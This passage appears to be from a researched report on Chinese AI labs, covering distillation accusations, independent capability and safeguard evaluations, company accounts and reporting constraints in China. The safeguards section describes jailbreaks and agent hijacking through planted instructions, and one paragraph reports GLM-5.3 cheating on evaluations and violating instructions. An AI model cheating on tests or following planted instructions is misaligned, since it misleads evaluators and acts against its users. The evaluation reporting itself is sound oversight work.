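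None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. In April, the embassy had dismissed similar claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China had insisted in July that its AI sector had progressed independently. These denials are general and do not address particular accounts or exchanges. China's internet regulator apparently took Anthropic's report more seriously, since it questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about passing on users' data.

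### The accusers' own interests

The accusers are also competitors, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for chip export controls, saying that labs need advanced chips to distill on a large scale. An independent auditor could examine a sample of the logs in confidence and report whether they support the totals, but no such audit appears to have taken place.

Other American companies have opposed a crackdown. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia and Meta had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to Chinese customers and Meta used distillation for an open-weight model it released in August. Microsoft signed even though its own researchers had supplied some of the first evidence against DeepSeek.

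Many critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on other people's writing without asking. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's moral complaint, but it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek or Moonshot used fraudulent accounts.

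### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Politicians tend to call distillation theft, but American law treats several possible wrongs separately.

| Charge | What the company must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | The lab accepted the terms and broke them | Intermediaries hide the customer, and a judgment is hard to enforce in China |
| Copyright infringement | The lab copied protected work that the company owns | AI-written text usually has no human author |
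| Theft of trade secrets | The lab used improper means to obtain valuable information that the company kept secret | Any paying customer can read ordinary answers |

A breach of terms is the easiest case to make. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and both it and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A lab that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, though the reseller probably had.

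A copyright claim would be weak because US law requires a human author, and the providers' terms generally give customers any rights in the answers. A trade-secret claim is more plausible for the hidden reasoning that companies take steps to protect. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether outputs collected on this scale count as trade secrets, and suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better where a lab used false credentials. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen payment cards, which would be a crime regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

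As of early December 2026, no American lab appears to have sued any of the five over distillation. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that companies prefer lobbying to suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand the accuser's logs. The accuser might not want that, but the logs would give outsiders much better evidence than another summary.

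### Government action and the effect of stronger defences

In an April 2026 memo the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In June it told government agencies to work with companies on protecting their models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. Z.ai had been listed in January 2025, but for helping China's military modernisation.

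The companies have relied more on technical defences, such as blocking suspicious requests, checking customers' identities and showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. The three agencies also recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. This could easily happen to researchers who send a model thousands of similar test questions.

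These defences offer a rough test of whether distillation matters, because Chinese labs that depend on the outputs of American models should progress more slowly when they lose access. Kratsios predicted something like this in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

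This is some of the most direct public evidence that a lab needed a rival's outputs, but it comes from one person and concerns one model. The same source expected the new limits on renting chips abroad to delay the release further, so it will be hard to separate the two causes of the delay. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three days before the report, the company released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three to four times its size.

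## Testing capability and safeguards independently

Outsiders can check claims about performance more thoroughly than claims about chips or training data, because they can test the weights directly. CAISI, the US government's testing center, has published assessments of Chinese models since September 2025. Its British counterpart (UK AISI) and a Japanese institute have also tested some of these models. They found the leading Chinese models several months behind the leading American ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which skills the testers measured.

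### How an evaluator checks a lab's scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. A lab can report accurate benchmark scores and still make its model look better than it is. The lab may leave out tests the model did badly on, or give the model more time and better tools than its rivals had. The training data may also have included the test questions, in which case a high score partly measures memorization.

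An evaluator first needs a copy of the model that the developer can't change. For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it had set up itself. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and matched the company's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A much lower score would have pointed to a mistake in CAISI's set-up.

Such mistakes can reverse a finding. In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in writing working attack code for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. As 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported, GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute's logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring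 tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. The institute could not tell which of the three changes had caused the improvement.

Reproducing a published score doesn't show whether the model had already seen the questions, so CAISI also used held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen.

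The evaluator also has to limit how much work each model may do. On agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps and uses tools, models often score higher when they can work for longer. CAISI gave all the models the same agent software and the same limit in "weighted tokens", which count text the model writes much more heavily than text it reads. CAISI says it also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 did well.

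### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The two sets of results differ on only some kinds of task.

| Benchmark | Skill | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
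|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
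| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on the first three tests in the table, none of which appear in DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek's description of V4 as close to the frontier is therefore about right for science and mathematics questions, but not for long programming tasks, cyber challenges or unfamiliar puzzles.

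Prior exposure to the questions may explain part of this pattern. In software, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. But the two benchmarks also set different kinds of work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure. V4 did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond as well, and CAISI built that test from challenges on a public website. (CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the tasks.)

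The older tests also leave little room for a gap in scores. All three models scored at least 92 per cent in mathematics, so even a much better model could score only a few points higher.

### Turning test scores into a lag in months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

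p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100 per cent as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as ability falls below it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which here came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so three mathematics tests together counted no more than one test of abstract reasoning.

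CAISI then expressed ability in points, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

In its later reports, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points. That would make the factor about 14, because "triple" is rounded.

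If V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance. If V4's chance is 10 per cent, GPT-5.5's is 58 per cent.

A 12.5-fold difference in odds can produce scores as close as 44 and 78 per cent because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose V4's chances on three tasks are 5, 50 and 95 per cent, an average of 50. At 12.5 times the odds, GPT-5.5's chances would be 40, 93 and nearly 100 per cent, an average of 77. Almost all of the gap comes from the two harder tasks.

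CAISI worked out the lag by finding the American model with a similar score and comparing release dates. American models gained roughly 460 points in the about eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or around 55 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error CAISI gives for V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters far more. The scoring model uses a single number for a model's ability at every task, but V4 is strong in mathematics and weak at porting software. The eight-month lag is an average over CAISI's five areas. It would be much smaller for someone who only needed answers to science questions, and might be larger for someone who wanted an agent for long programming jobs.

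### Later estimates of the gap

V4 was the third Chinese release in CAISI's series. In its September 2025 study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI had finished assessing the model by 8 July. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but reported a PortBench score of 42 per cent, slightly below V4's and far below Opus 4.8's 61 per cent.

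In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only cyber skills. It reported results for 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and for simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps.

| Model and release | Tester and subject | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
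| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

V4 did worse on the simulated networks, scoring below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

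For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag in cyber capability of six to ten months. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, but American cyber scores jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match that jump.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the test's top level on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. On a simulated network with 32 steps, K3 completed an average of 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

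The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They did not estimate K3's lag in months.

GLM-5.3, from August, is the newest Chinese model in the CAISI publications that NIST, the center's parent institute, had listed by early December. CAISI scored it at about 9.8 out of 16 (61 per cent) on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞. In July, CAISI had reported 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2.

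The scores are not strictly comparable, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task for GLM-5.3 and does not appear to have done so in July. The Japanese institute allowed one attempt and got 52 per cent, which would still put GLM-5.3 well above GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, an open-weight model seems to have nearly matched the leap made in April within about four months.

ExploitBench covers one narrow skill. The Japanese institute cautions that the software flaws in the test are already public, so the models may have learned about them in training. The institute also notes that the test runs the JavaScript engine on its own, without a real browser's other defences, so a high score does not show that a model could break into a real browser.

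### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

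Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for its own model and 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai called the cyber skills "emergent", saying they had appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software work.

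Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. The licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to host the model for others.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use their most capable cyber models. Z.ai had described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights that people download. The two-week delay gave Z.ai and its security partners time to look for problems, but it was short compared with the head start of four to seven months that UK AISI had measured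 for defenders.

Outside testing continued after the release. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular had found that the model succeeded in some multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated instructions. Cheating of this kind can inflate a capability score. Z.ai evidently knew of the risk, since its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the company blocked all but a few essential websites during ExploitBench to stop the model from cheating.

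### How well the safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers measure how often a model complies with such requests when they ask directly and when they use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. They also test whether the model is vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or other material the model reads while working, to make it act against its user's interests.

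In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. The American models complied with 8 per cent. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.

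GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it seemed to hold out longer against newly devised attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness.

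Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or simulated attacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI met similarly little resistance when it tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 earlier.

CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their services, but it tested the Chinese weights without any added filters, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of product. The results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading a Chinese model. They do not show how well Z.ai's own app or API would have done, or whether American labs are better at training refusals into the weights themselves.

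Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking has more lasting value because an agent's owner would not want to remove it.

### Objections to the official tests

PortBench is private, so nobody outside CAISI can check whether its tasks are sensible or its scoring fair. As of May, the center had promised a full description of the benchmark but not yet published one. Publishing the questions would let labs train on them. CAISI also reports results on public benchmarks, which others can repeat. Japan's institute ended up with 21.0 per cent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, almost exactly the 21.4 per cent that CAISI had published in July. That is good evidence that CAISI runs Chinese models competently, although it doesn't show that PortBench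 is sound.

Other private tests can rank models differently. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, an article by a team of security researchers, reports that the older GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws the team had discovered in real systems. That test had only ten scenarios, and readers cannot check it either, but its result is a reason not to treat any one private test as final.

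Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model's best performance, could also make Chinese models look worse than they are. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI tried harder to avoid this. For example, it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt.

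The same token budget also costs different amounts with different models. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts help a great deal with tasks a model solves occasionally, but not with tasks that require a skill it lacks altogether.

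CAISI clearly has a national interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Lutnick said its September 2025 study made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to the tests in advance, which would guard against picking results afterwards, but it did not publish a dated list that would let outsiders confirm this. It could also have chosen areas in which it expected American models to lead.

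Several of CAISI's findings, however, would not help promote American models. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was higher than the one Z.ai had claimed, even though Z.ai had also pooled results from what its model card calls three "revisions". UK AISI's own tests showed about the same lag in GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as CAISI's did, though the two institutes work together.

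Public leaderboards show a smaller gap than the government tests. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 points on an index of nine evaluations and ranks it eighth of 181 models. IT之家 reported that Z.ai used that score to place GLM-5.3 in the same class as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 overtook both American models on the front-end coding tests of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

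CAISI responds to such results with held-out tests, whereas Artificial Analysis uses several public benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, on which V4 had also looked close to the frontier. The two also have different rules on how many tokens a model may use. GLM-5.3 wrote 170 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 72 million, and a fixed token budget like CAISI's could lower the score of a model that writes so much.

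Arena's result is harder to attribute to memorised answers, because users write their own requests and judge the results. But building attractive web pages is a different skill from the ones CAISI tests. K3 could rank first in the world at building them in July 2026 and still complete barely half the steps of a simulated network attack.

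## Learning from staff, company records and the press in China

Outsiders have to rely on company records and people who know a lab to learn how much it spends, who controls it and whether its staff worry about safety, because they cannot learn these things by downloading a model's weights. Z.ai and MiniMax, as listed companies, have published far more about their finances than DeepSeek has.

### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

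Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The offer price valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax planned to start trading a day later at a valuation of up to HK$50.4 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026).

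Z.ai's figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and MiniMax's come from its draft listing document. The dollar amounts for Z.ai use a rate of 7.17 yuan to the dollar.

| | Z.ai, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan ($101 million) | $53 million |
| Research and development | 3.18 billion yuan ($444 million) | $180 million |
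| Net loss | 4.72 billion yuan ($658 million) | $512 million |
| Staff | 1,094 permanent employees | About 300 in research and development |

Both labs spent more than three times their revenue on research, but the net losses make their finances look worse than they were. Z.ai's early investors could demand their money back under certain conditions, so its accountants treated their stakes as debt. Growth in that debt added 937 million yuan to the 2025 loss, although Z.ai paid out no cash. Excluding that increase, staff share awards and listing costs, the loss was 3.18 billion yuan. The debt became ordinary shares when Z.ai listed.

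Z.ai's research spending rose by 45 per cent in 2025, partly because it paid more to outside suppliers of computing power. It spent at least 1.82 billion yuan (about $250 million) on research costs other than pay, probably mostly on computing. This minimum is its total research spending minus the 1.36 billion yuan cost of all its employees, including sales staff and managers. It is about 45 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's official training run, though it covers a year of experiments and several models.

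MiniMax reportedly spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, released in June 2025. In the first nine months of that year, the company spent 340 times as much on research and development, mainly on cloud services for training, though the larger sum also covered video, speech and music models.

The accounts are less useful for tracing chips, because both labs rent much of their computing power. Z.ai's capital spending fell by 84 per cent in 2025 because it had switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service, so the fall doesn't mean that it was cutting back. MiniMax told investors that it had developed its products without directly using material US technology, yet it trained M1 on Nvidia's H800s. The statement may be defensible if the chips belonged to MiniMax's cloud suppliers, but it could easily mislead a reader who didn't know that.

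Listed companies also have to describe their risks. The risks listed in Z.ai's annual announcement include its dependence on outside computing suppliers and China's increasingly strict regulation of AI. Z.ai's place on the US Entity List is not among them, but the company refers readers to a longer list of risks in its prospectus. MiniMax disclosed that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it for copyright infringement and could claim up to $75 million, though it considers the claims baseless. Lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, so a general warning is much weaker evidence of a problem than a specific lawsuit.

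Auditors check a company's financial statements, but they do not test its claims about its technology. Z.ai also says in its announcement that its models have "consistently ranked first globally in open-source", and that claim deserves no more trust there than it would in an advertisement.

### DeepSeek in the company registry

Even unlisted Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have to register their capital and shareholders, and data firms such as Tianyancha and Qichacha republish these records. In November 2026 IT之家 looked up DeepSeek's main company in the official registry and found that its registered capital had risen by 21.1 per cent, from 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan. The new shareholder was Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership with 31 outside investors. Chengyan owned 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, according to the Hangzhou news report *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

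The registry does not show what the investors paid. Registered capital is a nominal amount, and investors in a valuable company usually pay much more than the nominal value of their shares. DeepSeek had not given details by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Press reports put the investment at 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and DeepSeek's value afterward at 615.5 billion yuan.

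These two figures imply that the new investors received 17.1 per cent of the company. The figures appeared in the press on 30 October, almost three weeks before news outlets reported the registry change, so the close match with 17.265 per cent suggests that the leak was accurate. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) reported that Tencent supplied 9.57 per cent of the partnership's capital. That would be 10.1 billion yuan of the total, which also fits earlier reports of about 10 billion. But the registry cannot confirm the amounts, because the percentages would be the same if all the reported sums were twice the true ones.

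The records reveal more about who controls DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng owns 99 per cent of the firm that manages the partnership, and the outside investors have no votes. IT之家 cites an estimate that Liang holds about 67 per cent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. The investors include state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, and Yicai cites reports that state capital made up as much as 27 per cent of the round. The state's stake alone doesn't show whether officials influence DeepSeek's research.

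Outsiders would learn much more if DeepSeek listed its shares. Yicai reported market rumours that the company had hired CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, to prepare a listing in Shanghai and planned to file a prospectus by the end of 2026. According to 郑, an unnamed source confirmed CITIC's role to a Chinese newspaper. Shanghai prospectuses normally include three years of accounts, so this one could cover 2024, the year DeepSeek trained V3. The accounts would probably not give V3's full cost, but they would put an upper limit on it.

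### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek does not publish a staff list, but its papers name their authors. The V3 report groups them by role and marks those who had left the company. Other researchers can look up the names in publication databases and reconstruct each person's career from their earlier papers, as Zegart and Johnston describe in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*.

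In April 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Zegart and Johnston, examined the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. It found that about 24 per cent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent only a year there. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covered seven papers and 356 authors, including a core group of 31 who had worked on all seven.

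The update's main finding is that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never held a post outside China. This was true of 145 of the 271 authors whose affiliations could be found, or 53.5 per cent. No affiliation was found for the other 85. If all 85 had spent their whole careers in China, the share of all authors would be 65 per cent, and if none had, it would be 41 per cent, so "more than half" is probable but not certain. People with few earlier papers are the hardest to trace, and many of them may be recent Chinese graduates, which would push the true share up.

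The authors' median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the popularity of DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, so it does not show that DeepSeek hired better-known people. Author lists are also an imperfect guide to a company's workforce, because they can leave out people who run the servers or work on unpublished projects and can include people who have since left.

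### What Chinese reporters have found out

Chinese business publications, including Caixin, LatePost and 36Kr's Waves, followed these labs before most foreign reporters did. Liang gave Waves two long interviews before DeepSeek became famous abroad. In 2023 he said that High-Flyer's stock of AI chips had grown from one to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Foreign analysts were still using the 10,000 figure in 2025. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

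Liang also told Waves in 2024 that nobody on the V2 model's team had come back from overseas. That may have been true of V2, but it would be wrong to apply it to the whole company, because the Hoover researchers found 80 authors with a past or present American affiliation, most of whom now work in China. Statements about money can also go out of date. By November 2026 DeepSeek had reportedly raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds, including some of Liang's own money.

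Reporters have also obtained details that labs would not publish themselves. A source who had seen Moonshot's internal reviews told 李 that the company at one point in late 2024 spent more than 100 million yuan a month advertising Kimi, but that very few of the users who came through some of the adverts stayed. Moonshot's staff sometimes discuss mistakes under their own names. The researcher Flood Sung wrote in February 2025 that the team had recognised the promise of long chains of reasoning early, but had prioritised long documents because reasoning was expensive.

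Liang now seems to speak mainly to investors, and his remarks reach the public second-hand. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (2026) reports that in July he gave them a six-stage plan for reaching human-level AI. The fifth stage is AI that improves itself, and the sixth is robots. If the account is accurate, it reveals more about DeepSeek's long-term aims than any test of its current models could. But without a recording or transcript, readers can't check the wording or know what conditions Liang attached.

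Chinese outlets also depend on foreign ones. TMTPost credits foreign media for the details of DeepSeek's second funding round, and Bloomberg for the news that DeepSeek had invested in a robotics start-up. A Chinese article and an American one may therefore come from the same leak. Relaying reports can also introduce errors. When the Taiwanese financial site cnyes relayed a report that DeepSeek was training a model with two trillion weights, it misstated V4-Pro's active weights as 4.9 billion instead of 49 billion.

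### Censorship and access for reporters

In China only outlets with official approval may do original reporting on politics and public affairs. Business reporters have more freedom, particularly on products, funding and competition between companies. But censors can order any outlet to delete an article, and editors avoid subjects that might cause trouble. Chinese reporting is therefore likely to be better on Kimi's advertising budget than on smuggled chips or what security agencies ask of a lab. The lack of Chinese articles on those subjects is only weak evidence that nothing is happening.

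Foreign correspondents need a visa and a press card, which the government can refuse to renew. In March 2020 China expelled at least 13 American journalists from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Chinese citizens can work for foreign news bureaus as assistants but not as reporters. They also run greater risks than their foreign colleagues, who can leave the country. Many foreign articles about DeepSeek therefore rely on officials in Washington, investors or former employees abroad.

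First-hand accounts are rare and can disappear. A visitor reportedly posted an unconfirmed description of DeepSeek's offices in June 2026 and then deleted it. The visitor might have deleted it because the company complained, because it could have harmed the hosts or because it contained a mistake. Even a saved copy would describe only what one person saw on one visit.

### Passports and permission to travel

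In March 2025, The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* describes them as key employees, especially in research and development, who could not leave the country without approval. The stated purpose, according to dev.ua's quotation from the report, was to protect confidential information that could amount to "commercial or even state secrets".

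It was unclear whether DeepSeek or the authorities had imposed the travel restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. A company might hold passports to stop rivals from recruiting its engineers, while a government might be more worried about foreign intelligence services. The Decoder adds that officials in Zhejiang province were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, which makes official involvement in the restrictions more plausible. But all three articles depend on The Information's unnamed sources.

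In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to travel abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that China had long imposed such limits on academics and managers of state companies, but that extending them this far into the private sector was new. The rules reportedly cover founders, researchers and executives, though it is unclear how senior someone has to be. China had also stopped the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, from leaving the country.

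Approved trips are apparently still possible. In September 2026 cnyes relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek would brief the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI, alongside OpenAI and other companies. An official briefing is a poor substitute for an informal talk at a conference, where a researcher might mention a failed training run or a shortage of chips. If fewer researchers travel, foreign colleagues will have fewer chances to hear about such problems.

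### Secrecy laws and concerns about safety

An employee who talks to a foreign reporter may risk prison as well as their job. Under China's criminal law, giving trade secrets to a foreign organisation can bring a prison sentence of five years or more in serious cases. The penalty for giving away state secrets can be life imprisonment. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also requires people with access to secrets to get permission before they go abroad, and restrictions can continue after they leave their jobs. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover documents and data that concern national security and interests.

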